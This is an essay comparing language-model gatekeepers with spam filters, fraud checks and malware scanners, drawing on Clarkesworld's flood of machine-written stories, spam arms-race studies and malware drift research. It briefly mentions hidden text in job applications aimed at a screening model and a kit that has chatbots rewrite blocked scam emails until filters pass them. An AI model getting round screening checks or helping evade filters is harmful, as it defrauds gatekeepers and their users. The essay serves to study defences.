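# What the history of spam, fraud and malware suggests about language models as gatekeepers

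## What is a language model gatekeeper, and why compare it with a spam filter?

A gatekeeper is a person or system that decides which incoming items get through, such as which emails reach an inbox, which applicants get an interview, or which posts stay up on a website. Editors and clerks do this by reading, and spam filters are software that does it for email. In the last few years, organizations have begun to use large language models for it. These are the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, which takes in text and writes text in reply. Anyone who submits an item to a gatekeeper is a sender, and a sender who tries to get an item past the gatekeeper that it is meant to stop is an attacker. "Attacker" is a computer security term that sounds harsh for a would-be author using a chatbot, but it covers anyone who does this.

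The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* encountered many such authors in early 2023. Anyone may send it a story through a web form. It pays 12 cents a word, according to *AI Is Fueling a Science Fiction Scam That Hurts Publishers* (Burke, 2024), so a 4,000-word story earns its author $480, and about 1,100 stories arrive in an ordinary month. A few senders had been cheating for years. Neil Clarke, the magazine's editor, wrote in *A Concerning Trend* (2023) that nearly all of them were plagiarists, rare and clumsy enough to be a minor nuisance. After ChatGPT came out, online tutorials began telling people they could make money by submitting stories it wrote. By the middle of February, 38% of that month's submissions had led to a ban for the sender. Clarke closed the form on February 20. By noon that day, the magazine had received 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones that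 month, according to WGLT's *A sci-fi magazine has cut off submissions* (2023).

Clarke considered several ways to defend the submission form and disliked all of them. Commercial detectors missed some machine-written text, flagged some human writing, and cost more than a short fiction magazine could afford. Clarke noted that one vendor also sold authors a tool for evading detection. He said in Axios' *Science fiction mag swamped by AI-penned stories* (2023) that a submission fee would drive off too many legitimate authors, and he later told Burke that he expected scammers to pay it with stolen cards. Accepting work only from known authors would have shut out the new and foreign writers he most wanted to find.

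Clarke reopened submissions in March 2023 with a gate he designed himself, which is still in use. *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats* (Clarke, 2026) reports 14,805 submissions in 2025, excluding those that led to bans. Clarke explained the procedure in a May 2025 post. A program checks each story and moves suspicious ones to a separate queue, which he alone reads. He bans a sender only when he is certain. If he is 99% sure, he rejects the story and marks the author for closer scrutiny next time. Stories that the program has misjudged go back to the main queue after a delay of a few hours to a couple of weeks, and some have been published. The program saves no labor overall and has added a good deal to Clarke's own, but it acts as a "pressure valve" that keeps suspicious stories away from the rest of the staff. He wrote that he has had to revise it regularly as patterns shift, as also happens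 with malware and email spam. *How Clarkesworld Magazine has endured for two decades* (Liptak, 2026) recounts that the magazine turned twenty in October 2026, after 241 issues.

Clarke keeps secret how his check works, so outsiders cannot tell whether it uses a language model. In other cases, the model itself makes the judgment.

### How a language model judges an item

*AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) mentions employers that use AI to review applications, social media platforms that use it to moderate posts, and courts that use it to triage filings. These jobs require different kinds of output. An employer with 2,000 résumés for one vacancy needs a ranking, so that a recruiter can read the best fifty. A platform needs to know whether each post breaks its rules. A court office needs to know where each filing should go and how soon, so that an urgent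 custody motion reaches a judge today and an incomplete form goes back to the person who filed it.

The underlying machinery is much the same in each case, and moderation is the clearest example because engineers have published the details. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta builds the input by joining an instruction that states the task, the policy (the written rules) and the content for review. The sample prompt includes the post, along with the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts. The post is content evidence, which comes from the item itself, while the account details are sender evidence, which concerns whoever sent it. The prompt then has the model go through the rules one at a time, answer true or false for each, and give a final assessment.

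The model returns its reasoning, a label, and the probability it assigns to the answer "violation", which serves as the score. The reasoning has usually determined the label by the time the model reaches it, so the probability tends to be close to 0 or 1 and is little help in identifying doubtful cases. Liu and colleagues therefore have the model reason through the same item several times and average the results.

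A language model gatekeeper's decisions depend largely on its policy, the written rules it applies. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) accompanies a model that anyone can download and that sorts content by whatever rules its operator supplies. The guide recommends that a policy contain an instruction, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and does not violate it, and a few short examples close to the boundary. Its sample spam policy has graded levels. An unrequested advertisement for an online course is spam of medium confidence, and the gate rejects it. A message claiming that the recipient's account is locked and asking for a password falls in the most severe class, which the model must both reject and escalate. The operator can ask for a single digit in reply, or for a label with the rule number, a level of confidence and a sentence or two of justification. The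 operator can change the rules by editing the text, without retraining the model.

Examples can replace much of the written policy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes prompts with ten labeled posts for each of nine kinds of violation, from nudity to threats. That many examples would not have fit in the input of the downloadable models, so the researchers split the task into three calls, one each for sexual content, graphic content and hostility.

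Still, a language model is not the best tool for every gate. OpenAI itself says that a conventional classifier, a program that has learned one sorting task from thousands of labeled examples, runs faster and cheaper and will probably do better on that task. It advises filtering with something small first and using the language model only for the items that need it. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Turk, 2026) argues that a written policy in the prompt does not completely control what the model does. Turk adds that price, bias and weaker performance outside English have kept language models from working widely as moderators on their own, but expects those obstacles to shrink.

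### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Spam filters, an older kind of gatekeeper, work in a similar way. *Email Spam Filtering* (Cormack, 2008), a survey of the field, defines a spam filter as an automated technique for identifying spam in order to prevent its delivery. The filter examines each message as it arrives and can use the words in the message, a memory of earlier messages, and outside resources such as blacklists. It sends mail it classifies as good to the inbox and the rest to a quarantine folder that the user rarely opens. If the user reports a mistake they find there, the filter can learn from the correction.

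A malware scanner does this for files. It compares each program with traces of known malicious ones, looks for suspicious behavior, and blocks or isolates whatever it catches. A fraud filter scores each card payment before approval, using factors such as the amount, the place and the cardholder's habits. The bank then approves the payment, declines it or asks the customer to confirm.

Most of these systems compute a score and stop an item when its score crosses a threshold. Cormack points out that users may be able to move the threshold, depending on whether they mind spam in the inbox more than good mail in quarantine. Liu and colleagues treat the language model's probability as such a score, and set the threshold by testing on labeled cases until the results meet a chosen target.

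Wherever the threshold sits, the gate makes two kinds of error. A false positive is an acceptable item that the gate stops, such as an honest story in Clarke's suspicious queue. A false negative is an unacceptable item that the gate lets through. A stricter threshold produces more false positives and fewer false negatives. False negatives are harder to notice, because the author of a wrongly rejected story may complain, whereas a machine-written story that passes for human looks like any other story. In 2023 Clarke had no doubt that several of the stories he had rejected in the ordinary way were machine-written ones that had escaped detection, but he could not count them.

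The chance that a flag is correct depends heavily on the base rate, the share of unacceptable items among everything that arrives. Suppose an employer receives 100,000 applications and 1% of them are manipulated, for instance by hidden text addressed to the screening model. That makes 1,000 manipulated applications and 99,000 honest ones. If a detector catches 90% of the manipulated applications and wrongly flags only 1% of the honest ones, it flags 900 manipulated applications and 990 honest ones. Fewer than half of its 1,890 flags are correct.

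The general rule is short. If *b* is the base rate, *t* the share of bad items that the detector catches and *f* the share of good items that it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are correct is *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*). Here is the same detector with 100,000 items at four base rates:

| Base rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
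| 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 40% | 36,000 | 600 | 98% |

In February 2023, *Clarkesworld* was close to the bottom row, since machines wrote 500 of its 1,200 stories. Most employers presumably hope they are nearer the top, and if they are, they should trust each flag much less.

Overall accuracy does not reveal the problem. At a base rate of 1%, the detector judges 98.9% of the applications correctly, while a gate that let every application through would judge 99% correctly. A higher threshold helps somewhat. If the detector caught only 70% of the manipulated applications but wrongly flagged just 0.2% of the honest ones, about 78% of its flags would be right, but it would miss 300 manipulated applications instead of 100.

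How the operator handles a flag therefore matters as much as the detector. Clarke reads every flagged story, so a false positive makes the author wait and takes some of Clarke's time. An employer who automatically rejects flagged applicants turns away 990 honest people to stop 900 others, and probably never learns that the 990 were honest.

### Why the comparison is worth making

Spam filters and language model gatekeepers work in similar circumstances: sending takes little money or effort, a machine judges what is sent, and the senders adapt to the machine. The first circumstance leads to the other two. Cormack writes that spam is profitable even if one recipient in ten thousand or fewer responds, because each message costs so little to send. A person who can produce a story in minutes can likewise keep submitting after many rejections. The submissions to *Clarkesworld* did not even depend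 on anyone succeeding. Clarke told Burke that the people who make the tutorials know that the scheme fails, but they earn their money from views and courses, and their customers keep submitting, so even a gatekeeper that made no mistakes might not have stopped the submissions.

Schneier, who writes about computer security, and Sanders base their version of the comparison on effort. Institutions that accept submissions used to rely on the difficulty of writing to limit how many they received. Language models removed that difficulty, and the people who receive the submissions cannot keep up. Schneier and Sanders describe the result as an arms race in which both sides apply the same technology and keep revising it against each other. They see no way to switch the technology off, since capable models can run on a laptop. They recommend that institutions use AI to cope with the volume, "even though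 the defensive AI will never achieve supremacy".

Schneier and Sanders do not regard all of this as loss. Well-funded researchers have long hired people to help write their papers, and wealthy job seekers have had help with their cover letters. Now a scientist who writes in a second language can get the same help from a machine. Some institutions, including science, may come out stronger. Schneier and Sanders object to deceit, such as a candidate who lies about experience or a lobbyist who passes off a batch of letters as the opinions of separate citizens. If they are right to draw the line there, a gatekeeper that rejects all machine-assisted writing will reject many honest people. It is also less clear what to block than it is in email, where Cormack estimates that people seriously disagree about perhaps 3% of messages at most.

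The essay gives examples and no measurements, so "never" is a prediction, and *Clarkesworld* only partly supports it. Schneier and Sanders say that the magazine claims to have an adequate way of separating human stories from machine ones, and they wonder how long it will last. Clarke claims less, since his software only sorts submissions and he makes the decisions. He has worked this way since March 2023, but he says that partly generated stories are now replacing fully generated ones. In 2025 the number of stories he suspected but was not sure about rose by about 130 a month, which was roughly all of the year's growth in submissions. Schneier and Sanders expect that outlets which want only human writing will eventually have to limit themselves to authors they trust. These outlets would then rely on evidence about the sender instead of the content, which Clarke has been trying to avoid.

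The comparison has limits, if only because a language model reads its instructions and the item it judges as one run of text. Still, attackers and defenders have fought over spam, payment fraud and malware for three decades, and people took measurements along the way. This record bears on questions where the essay has only expectations. One is the adaptation lag, which is how long a new defense works before attackers change their behavior and weaken it. Another is the cost asymmetry between an attempt that costs the sender almost nothing and the work of dealing with it at the receiving end. The record should also show whether any defenses stayed useful for years, and what those had in common. The hardest question to answer from it is where such a contest settles, if it does. Economists would look for an equilibrium, a state in which neither side gains by changing its behavior alone, and a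 lot of spam can still reach the inbox in an equilibrium.

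## How fast did spammers adapt to new filters?

Spammers changed different parts of their mail at different speeds. The wording of a campaign often lasted about a week. A trick for getting past filters could last for years after filters began checking for it, and the machinery that sent the mail changed even more slowly. How long spammers take to adapt to a filter therefore depends on which of these the filter relies on.

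### From keyword rules to word counts

Early filters looked for telltale words. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham reported that a search for "click" alone caught 79.7% of the spam he had collected and wrongly stopped only 1.2% of his good mail. He spent about six months writing rules of this kind, but the last few percent of spam were very hard to catch, and stricter rules stopped more good mail. MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003) describes how spammers also started using misspellings that easily evaded such rules, such as "V1agra", "FREEE Offer" and "un$ubscribe".

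In 1998 Mehran Sahami and colleagues published a filter that weighed many signs of spam together, including 35 phrases, such as "be over 21", and twenty other features. In his history *Spam* (2013), Finn Brunton finds those twenty features almost entirely wrong a decade later. The designers had assumed that spam rarely carries attachments, arrives at night, and almost never comes from university addresses. Spammers went on to attach viruses, forge university addresses and hijack university servers. Some rules failed even though spammers had not adapted to them. SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter, counted a date in 2010 as a sign of spam because 2010 was far in the future when its developers wrote the rule.

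Graham's alternative was a program that counts words in the user's own mail. He began with about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 good ones. If a word occurs *s* times in *S* spam messages and *g* times in *G* good ones, its spam probability is

*p* = (*s*/*S*) / (*s*/*S* + 2*g*/*G*).

The 2 biases the filter toward letting mail through. A word that occurs 40 times in the spam and 5 times in the good mail gets a value of 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0025), or 0.8. Graham kept every value between 0.01 and 0.99 and gave 0.4 to words that were new to the program. For each new message, the program combines the fifteen word values furthest from 0.5 and treats the message as spam if the result is above 0.9. Fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages got past the filter.

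This is called a Bayesian filter because it combines the evidence using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. Researchers had applied the idea to spam in 1998, but Brunton notes that one early version blocked 1.16% of good mail, compared with 0.03% for Graham's. Misspelling words also backfires against this kind of filter. Friends and colleagues don't write "V1agra", so once the filter has learned from a few copies, the misspelled word is stronger evidence of spam than the correct one.

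### How padding lowers the score

To combine the words, the filter multiplies their probabilities together and compares the product with the product of the opposite probabilities:

score = *p*₁*p*₂… / (*p*₁*p*₂… + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…).

In Graham's mail, "sex" had a spam probability of 0.97 and "sexy" 0.99. A message with only those two words as evidence scores 0.9603 / (0.9603 + 0.0003), or 99.97%. The spammer could add words that occur in Graham's ordinary mail and almost never in spam. Graham wrote about programming, so the language names "Perl", "Python" and "Tcl" each had a spam probability of 0.01.

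| Words the filter weighs | Score | Result at a threshold of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| sex, sexy | 99.97% | stopped |
| sex, sexy, Perl | 97% | stopped |
| sex, sexy, Perl, Python | 25% | let through |
| sex, sexy, Perl, Python, Tcl | 0.3% | let through |

Each innocent word divides the odds that the message is spam by 99. "Perl" exactly cancels "sexy", and "Python" outweighs "sex".

But the spammer has to know which words to add. A word that isn't in the filter's training mail gets a spam probability of 0.4, too close to neutral to rank among the fifteen strongest words if the message contains more telling ones. Graham shows one advertisement that got through by luck. Twelve of its fifteen strongest words indicated good mail, including several programming terms and the name of a friend of his. The same message would probably have failed against anyone else's filter. He therefore argued for training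 a separate filter on each user's mail, because a spammer who tunes a message against one filter learns little about the others.

Padding is a more serious problem where many people share a filter. Steve Webb's thesis, *Automatic identification and removal of low quality online information* (2008), develops an attack with "camouflaged messages" and proposes two remedies. One gives unequal weight to signs of spam and signs of good mail. The other uses evidence outside the text, such as the web links in the message. Padding has not gone away, as Antipov (2026) shows in *ИИ-фильтр почты обвели вокруг пальца тем же трюком, что и в нулевых* ("AI mail filter fooled with the same trick as in the 2000s").

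### Hidden text and varied copies

Spammers also used HTML, the code that formats web pages, to hide words from filters. A mail program displayed a normal message, but the raw text that the filter read was gibberish. *2003 MIT Spam Conference* (;login:, 2003) reports a speaker's advice that filters should read what appears on the user's screen.

Spammers then put the message into a picture. Terry Zink, who worked on spam at Microsoft, noted in *How long does a spam run last, anyways?* (2006) that spam had moved from text toward images in the two years since he started there. The security company Kaspersky called graphics the distinguishing feature of that year's spam. Thomas and Samosseiko report in *The game goes on* that spammers also randomized the images, which defeats filters that look for exact copies of known spam. Yet image spam may have been less common than people thought. Wang,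 Irani and Pu, in *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years*, examined 5.1 million spam messages from 1998 to 2013 and found image attachments in fewer than 5% of them throughout the period. People who complained about image spam were presumably describing what reached their inboxes, and image spam was good at getting past filters.

Spammers can also vary the text from copy to copy. Some filters compute a checksum, a short fingerprint of the message, and compare it with the fingerprints of known spam. Changing a single word is enough to change the fingerprint. Graham predicted that if these filters became a serious obstacle, spammers would switch to "mad-lib" templates, whose blanks a program fills differently each time. Campaigns were short in any case. Zink tracked one from September 2004 with the subject line "Dan Rather must be fired!", about an American news anchor, that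 lasted nine days. Most of the later ones he saw ran for about a week.

### Six filter releases against twelve years of spam

Guerra, Guedes and colleagues measured how quickly spammers adapted most directly in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010). They ran old and new spam through old and new versions of SpamAssassin. Each SpamAssassin rule tests for one feature, such as "Viagra" misspelled as "Viaggra", and adds points to the score of any message that has it. A message with more than about 5 points counts as spam.

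The researchers ran 2,223,353 spam messages from 1998 to 2010 through each of six filter releases, dated October 2002 to June 2009. The messages came from spam traps, which are addresses that exist only to attract spam. The researchers switched off the rules that consult blacklists of sending machines, because old copies of those lists were often unavailable. Between the 2002 and 2003 releases, the filter's developers removed 347 of 655 rules and added 283.

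Guerra and colleagues first counted how many of each release's new rules an average message triggered, year by year. For every release, the count peaked in the year it came out, then fell for all but the 2009 release, which spammers had had little time to react to. They then compared the full releases and identified the one with the most rules triggered by each message. Every release except the oldest did best on spam from the year before it came out. Release 3.2.0, from January 2007, was the best match for more than 65% of the spam from 2006 but less than 30% of the spam from 2007. They concluded that spammers notice when a filter detects a tactic and start to drop it.

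That would make the adaptation lag shorter than a year, but adaptation may not explain the whole drop. Developers write rules for spam they have already seen, so a release would fit the previous year's spam best even if no spammer ever looked at its rules. The archive also changed. Wang and colleagues, who used a longer run of it, explain that one spam trap received a flood of mail in 2006, mostly duplicates, and that its owner disabled it after that year. If release 3.2.0 happened to fit those duplicates well, closing the trap would have caused part of the drop.

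A release with a smaller share of best matches may still have been catching spam. Guerra and colleagues also sorted the messages into four groups by which releases caught them. The table shows how much of each group each release caught with its content rules alone.

| Group, with its share of all messages | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Classical" spam, such as undisguised drug advertisements (41%) | 57% | 79% | 83% | 88% | 98% | 97% |
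| Spam that became the most common kind around 2004 (36%) | 7% | 6% | 2% | 22% | 100% | 99% |
| Spam that grew from 2007 (12%) | 18% | 20% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Spam mostly from before 2002 (11%) | 17% | 15% | 2% | 2% | 33% | 0% |

The developers were slower to adapt than the spammers. The kind of spam that took over around 2004 mostly got past the content rules until January 2007. Guerra and colleagues noticed that the developers seemed to write rules for a kind of spam only once it exceeded about 10% of the total. SpamAssassin users at the time could also use blacklists, so they presumably saw less of this spam than the table implies.

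Spammers kept sending some of the spam that the filter had learned to catch. The kind that took over around 2004 still made up almost half of all spam in 2010, three years after a release that caught all of it. In 2010 the newest release was the best match for 60% of spam, the 2007 release for more than 15%, and older ones for the rest. Guerra and colleagues suggest that some spammers were still using old bulk-mail software, or still believed in the old methods. The bottom row of the table shows a danger in updating filters. The 2007 release caught a third of the old spam in that row and the 2009 release caught none, and this kind had begun to grow slightly again. Guerra and colleagues proposed combining old filters with new ones.

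### Techniques that died out and techniques that stayed

Calton Pu and Steve Webb had already named the two outcomes in a 2006 paper, *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques*, which tracked how often each SpamAssassin rule matched from month to month. They called it extinction when a technique declined to zero or nearly zero, and coexistence when spammers kept using it through the end of the study even though filters could detect it. They labeled trends too erratic for either category "complex."

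Hiding words with HTML code was a case of extinction. Its use rose in 2003 and then slowly declined. Pu and Webb attributed the decline to filters detecting the technique. Guerra and colleagues found that SpamAssassin first included rules against it in its June 2004 release, and they took this to confirm the explanation. But the decline had begun at the end of 2003, so if filters caused it, other filters must have started it.

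Some spammers put characters in the subject line that email standards forbid there. SpamAssassin began to detect this in 2003, when about 1% of spam did it, but spammers continued, a case of coexistence. The share averaged about 5% afterwards and dropped only after 2008.

Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends* (2008), repeated the study with 169,274 spam messages from a personal mail server and from a service for about 3,000 school users in South Africa. They classed 51% of the techniques as extinct, 31% as coexisting and 18% as complex, where Pu and Webb had found 48%, 13% and 39%. The shares of extinct techniques are close but hard to compare, because Pu and Webb had not published their method of classification. Irwin and Friedman had to invent one, and they used a newer SpamAssassin with different rules. Their definition of extinction also includes techniques that never appeared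 in the mail, which inflates the number. A fair summary of both studies is that roughly half of all techniques disappeared within a few years, though neither shows how many disappeared because of filters.

### Why some rules lasted

Some people who measured spam at the time thought it hardly changed. Terry Sullivan used about 2,500 messages from two and a half years to test the belief that spammers' tactics change rapidly. In *Update from the Analysis & Characterization Group* (2003), a post to the Anti-Spam Research Group's mailing list, he wrote that spam does change, "but *very* slowly", with long quiet periods between shifts. According to Guerra and colleagues' summary, he reduced SpamAssassin's results to two dimensions that kept 86% of the information, with 70% in the one that stayed constant over time and 16% in the one that changed.

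Sullivan's sample came from one person's mail. Juntunen (2004) had saved all the spam he received since late 2000, about 12,000 messages, and run it through one SpamAssassin release. A single release detects only the features its rules test for, so the data would miss any new trick that had no rule yet. The messages also end in 2003, when Bayesian filters had only just begun to spread. Guerra and colleagues suspect that spam changed more slowly before 2002, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

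A filter rule could remain useful even when anybody could read it. *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule*, by Justin Mason, who worked on SpamAssassin, follows a rule that looked for a particular format in the line of characters separating the parts of an email. The format appeared in 17.46% of the project's spam collection and in none of its good mail. The rule went into SpamAssassin's public code in May 2004 and into a release that September. It worked about equally well throughout those four months and faded only slowly after the release, still matching a good portion of spam in May 2005. Mason guessed that many spammers used pirated copies of spamming software and could not get updates, and that SpamAssassin was a minor target compared with the millions of people behind AOL's filters.

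Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009), in *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, measured how quickly a trained filter loses accuracy. They trained a filter on a month of a user's mail, then tested it on mail from up to ten months later. The error rate was, in effect, the chance that the filter scored a random spam message as less likely to be spam than a random good one. It rose from about 0.015% to 0.025% for one user, and from 0.02% to between 0.1% and 0.2% in about half a year for another. Even the older filters still ranked nearly all mail correctly.

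Martins da Cruz and Cormack also separated the body of each message from its headers, which record how the message was made and the route it took. A filter given only the headers did nearly as well as one given the whole message, while a filter given only the body did much worse and lost effectiveness faster. Spammers rewrite their text to get past filters, but Martins da Cruz and Cormack suggest that the way spammers send it, through networks of hijacked computers, changes little from month to month.

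The techniques Guerra and colleagues list fit this explanation. After SpamAssassin began to detect them, subject lines in capitals fell from 13% of spam to 1%, and invalid dates from 23% to 4%. A spammer can correct either by editing a template or changing a setting. Five of the ten surviving techniques they list concern the name a sending machine gives when it connects to the receiving server. Unlike a real mail server, a hijacked home computer often gives its numerical internet address or no proper name. The spammer cannot easily fix that across thousands of other people's computers. One of these signs rose from 2% of spam to 9% after SpamAssassin added a rule for it, probably because more spam was coming from such networks.

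A rule lasted if it tested something that was hard for spammers to change. Mason's rule was moderately hard to evade, because only whoever maintained the spamming software could remove the telltale format. Rules also lasted longer if few spammers cared about getting past the filter.

### Spam written by language models

Wording was always the easiest thing for spammers to change, and language models have made it easier. In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) used a detector for machine-written text and found that by April 2025 language models had written at least 51% of the spam in their data. The share was about 14% for business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as, say, a manager or a supplier to get money out of a company. They also found signs that attackers use the models to polish their English and to produce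 several versions of one message, as Graham's mad-lib templates would have done.

It is much less certain that this spam gets past filters more often. The security company Barracuda, which collaborated on the study, says in *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) that the more formal, more correct language "likely" helps. Hao told TechRepublic that attackers mainly use AI to evade filters and remove errors, and he said in Columbia Engineering's announcement that they were improving their emails "rather than altering attack strategies". Both statements describe what attackers are trying to do. Finding out whether it works would require comparing how often machine-written and human-written messages get past the same filter, and the 51% figure doesn't measure that. Asaf Cidon, Hao's adviser, told TechRepublic that nobody should worry about AI-generated spam for now, as long as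 it remains text.

There is better evidence on how people respond to phishing, which is email that tricks them into clicking a harmful link or giving up a password. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* describes an experiment with 7,700 participants. Generic phishing emails got about the same share of clicks whether a person or a model wrote them. When a program searched the web for information about each recipient and a model then wrote a personal email, the click rate almost tripled, at very little cost.

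The experiment also has implications for filters, although it did not test any. Graham thought that spammers could beat a Bayesian filter only by making their mail indistinguishable from the recipient's ordinary mail, and that this would severely constrain them. A program that looks up where someone works and what they work on can find many of the words typical of that person's ordinary mail, which a spammer in 2002 had to guess. This removes much of the constraint on the text, but Graham expected the headers to be even harder to disguise, and better writing doesn't help a spammer disguise them.

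Companies that sell email security say the change is already under way. *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (The Hacker News, 2026) relays one such claim from Proofpoint, which was promoting its own detection method at the time. *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, 2026) offers stronger evidence by describing TheMailer, a $6,000 kit for attackers. The kit tests a scam email against spam filters, has a chatbot rewrite it if they block it, and repeats this until the email gets through. It also strips out patterns typical of machine writing. With such a kit, the time attackers need to adapt their wording shrinks from days to however long a few rewrites take.

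## How fast did malware authors and fraudsters adapt?

Malware authors automated this kind of rewriting long before scammers had chatbots. Early antivirus programs recognized malware by its signature, a fingerprint of a known malicious file. An analyst had to get the file before the vendor could send customers a signature for it. Malware authors responded with packers, programs that compress or scramble another program and restore it when it runs. A repacked copy has a new fingerprint but does the same thing, so a signature could go out of date as soon as the author packed the file again. Legitimate software companies use packers too, so an antivirus program can't simply block every packed file.

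Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) collected files for 64 weeks from September 2023 for *EMBER2024*. They took only files new to VirusTotal, a website that checks uploads with about 70 antivirus products, and threw out any that nearly matched one already picked that week. Even so, twelve malware families (groups of related programs) accounted for 550,087 of the 1.6 million malicious files. A signature that matched one exact file would have missed the rest of its family.

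Vendors therefore added methods that can flag files they haven't seen before. They use heuristics, which are hand-written rules about suspicious features, much like SpamAssassin's. They also train classifiers on labeled files. Joyce and colleagues trained one that uses up to 2,568 measurements of each file, including its size, the text inside it and details of its digital certificate. Vendors also monitor what a program does when it runs, which repacking doesn't change.

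Antivirus products still use signatures alongside these methods, and some new malware still gets past all of them. Joyce and colleagues found 6,315 malicious files that none of the 70 or so products on VirusTotal flagged at first. When VirusTotal scanned the files again at least 30 days later, five or more unrelated products flagged each one. The scans were too far apart to show whether the vendors took a day or a month to catch up.

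### Training on the past and testing on the future

By the late 2010s, researchers were reporting F1 scores of up to 0.99 for learned classifiers of Android malware. F1 combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of malware caught), and a perfect score is 1. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) argued that the way researchers ran their tests had inflated these scores.

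They gathered 129,728 Android apps from January 2014 to December 2016. About 10% were malware, which is close to most estimates of the share among real apps. They then tested two well-known classifiers. DREBIN looks at features such as the permissions an app requests, and MaMaDroid looks at which functions call which others. The usual test, cross-validation, splits the apps at random into ten parts, trains the classifier on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has had its turn. Pendlebury and colleagues compared that with tests that treated time differently:

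| How the researchers split the apps | DREBIN, F1 | MaMaDroid, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new apps mixed at random | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on later apps, tested on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malware and good apps taken from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the bottom row resembles real use. Random mixing puts members of nearly every malware family into the training data, so the classifier only has to recognize relatives of malware it trained on. In real use, it also has to detect families that appeared after its training. Android gains new functions over time, so if the malware and good apps come from different periods, a classifier can score well by telling old apps from new ones without learning much about malware.

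A high share of malware in the test data also inflated scores. MaMaDroid's developers had reported their 0.99 on a collection that was 86% malware. Pendlebury and colleagues trained MaMaDroid on 2014 apps, 90% of them malware, and tested it on the later years. The same classifier scored 0.96 when 90% of the test apps were malware and 0.30 when 10% were.

When the training data contained a realistic proportion of malware, most of both classifiers' errors were missed malware, and few of them would have led to complaints. Over the two test years, DREBIN wrongly flagged 965 good apps and missed 3,851 malicious ones. MaMaDroid wrongly flagged 274 and missed 5,689.

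Retraining helps, even with few new labels. Each month, Pendlebury and colleagues labeled the 1% of apps with the least certain classifications and added them to the training data. This took 709 labels over two years and raised DREBIN's average F1 from 0.58 to 0.71. Labeling 10% of the apps, or 7,189, raised it to 0.80, and labeling all 71,988 raised it to 0.82, still short of the 0.91 from the random split. They cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day by hand, so the smallest option would take nine days and the largest about 900. Results in practice would probably be somewhat worse, because the experiment used antivirus labels that had had at least a year to stabilize. The extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), ran similar tests on Windows programs and PDF files and found decay there too.

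This is evidence of drift, and only indirectly of adaptation. DREBIN and MaMaDroid were academic projects, and presumably few malware authors cared about evading them. The classifiers decayed anyway, because new malware families replaced old ones and Android changed. A classifier that attackers are trying to evade should decay faster.

### Drift measurements from 2025 and 2026

Over a few weeks, drift can be small. Joyce and colleagues trained a classifier on the first 52 weeks of EMBER2024 and tested it on the last 12. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of good files, it caught 94.5% of the malware.

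The classifier did worse on unfamiliar malware. Joyce and colleagues used a score that summarizes precision and recall across all thresholds, with 1 as perfect. The classifier scored 0.997 on the whole test set, 0.899 on 2,709 files from 75 families that were missing from the training data, and 0.572 on the 6,315 files that had initially escaped every antivirus product. Part of these drops comes from the share of malware in each test, which was half in the full test set, compared with about 1% in the test of new families and 2% in the test of evasive files. But the evasive files scored much lower than the new families even though malware made up a larger share of their test, so they were harder to recognize.

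*EMBER2024* and *TESSERACT* both count a file as harmless if no antivirus product flags it, even in a later scan. Malware that no product ever flagged is therefore labeled harmless, and the true decay may be worse than the measured decay.

The decline is clearer over longer periods. *AsmRAG* (2026) reports tests on files from June 2023 to December 2024, split by date into four equal groups. The F1 score of an EMBER-type classifier fell steadily from 0.948 on the oldest group to 0.905 on the newest. The score of AsmRAG, which uses a language model and looks up known code that does similar things, fell from 0.968 to 0.951.

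*Moirae* (2026) covers a longer period of Android apps. One classifier trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 correctly classified 92.5% of apps in 2017 and 61.5% in 2021. Moirae, a system of AI agents that monitors each app as it runs and needs no training on labeled malware, kept its accuracy between about 87% and 92% throughout. It still missed about 23% of the malware in 2021, partly because some malicious apps did nothing suspicious while they were being monitored.

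These results suggest that language models degrade more slowly than older classifiers, but the comparison probably overstates their advantage. The model inside Moirae most likely learned from text written after 2021, which may include descriptions of the malware in the test. If so, it had a benefit that *TESSERACT* was designed to remove. Neither test involved attackers trying to get past the language model.

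Other recent work finds the same pattern. Some malware generates long lists of web addresses by formula, so that it can still reach its operators if someone shuts one address down. *DRIFT* (2026) reports that three detectors of such addresses missed sharply more of them as the gap between the training year and the test year grew. Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026), in *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, trained separate sets of rules on successive two-month slices of the EMBER2024 dataset. For every pair of malware families they compared, bigger changes in the rules came with bigger losses of accuracy. Researchers can now study drift over much longer periods with *LAMDA* (2025), a collection of more than a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025.

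### Microsoft blocks macros

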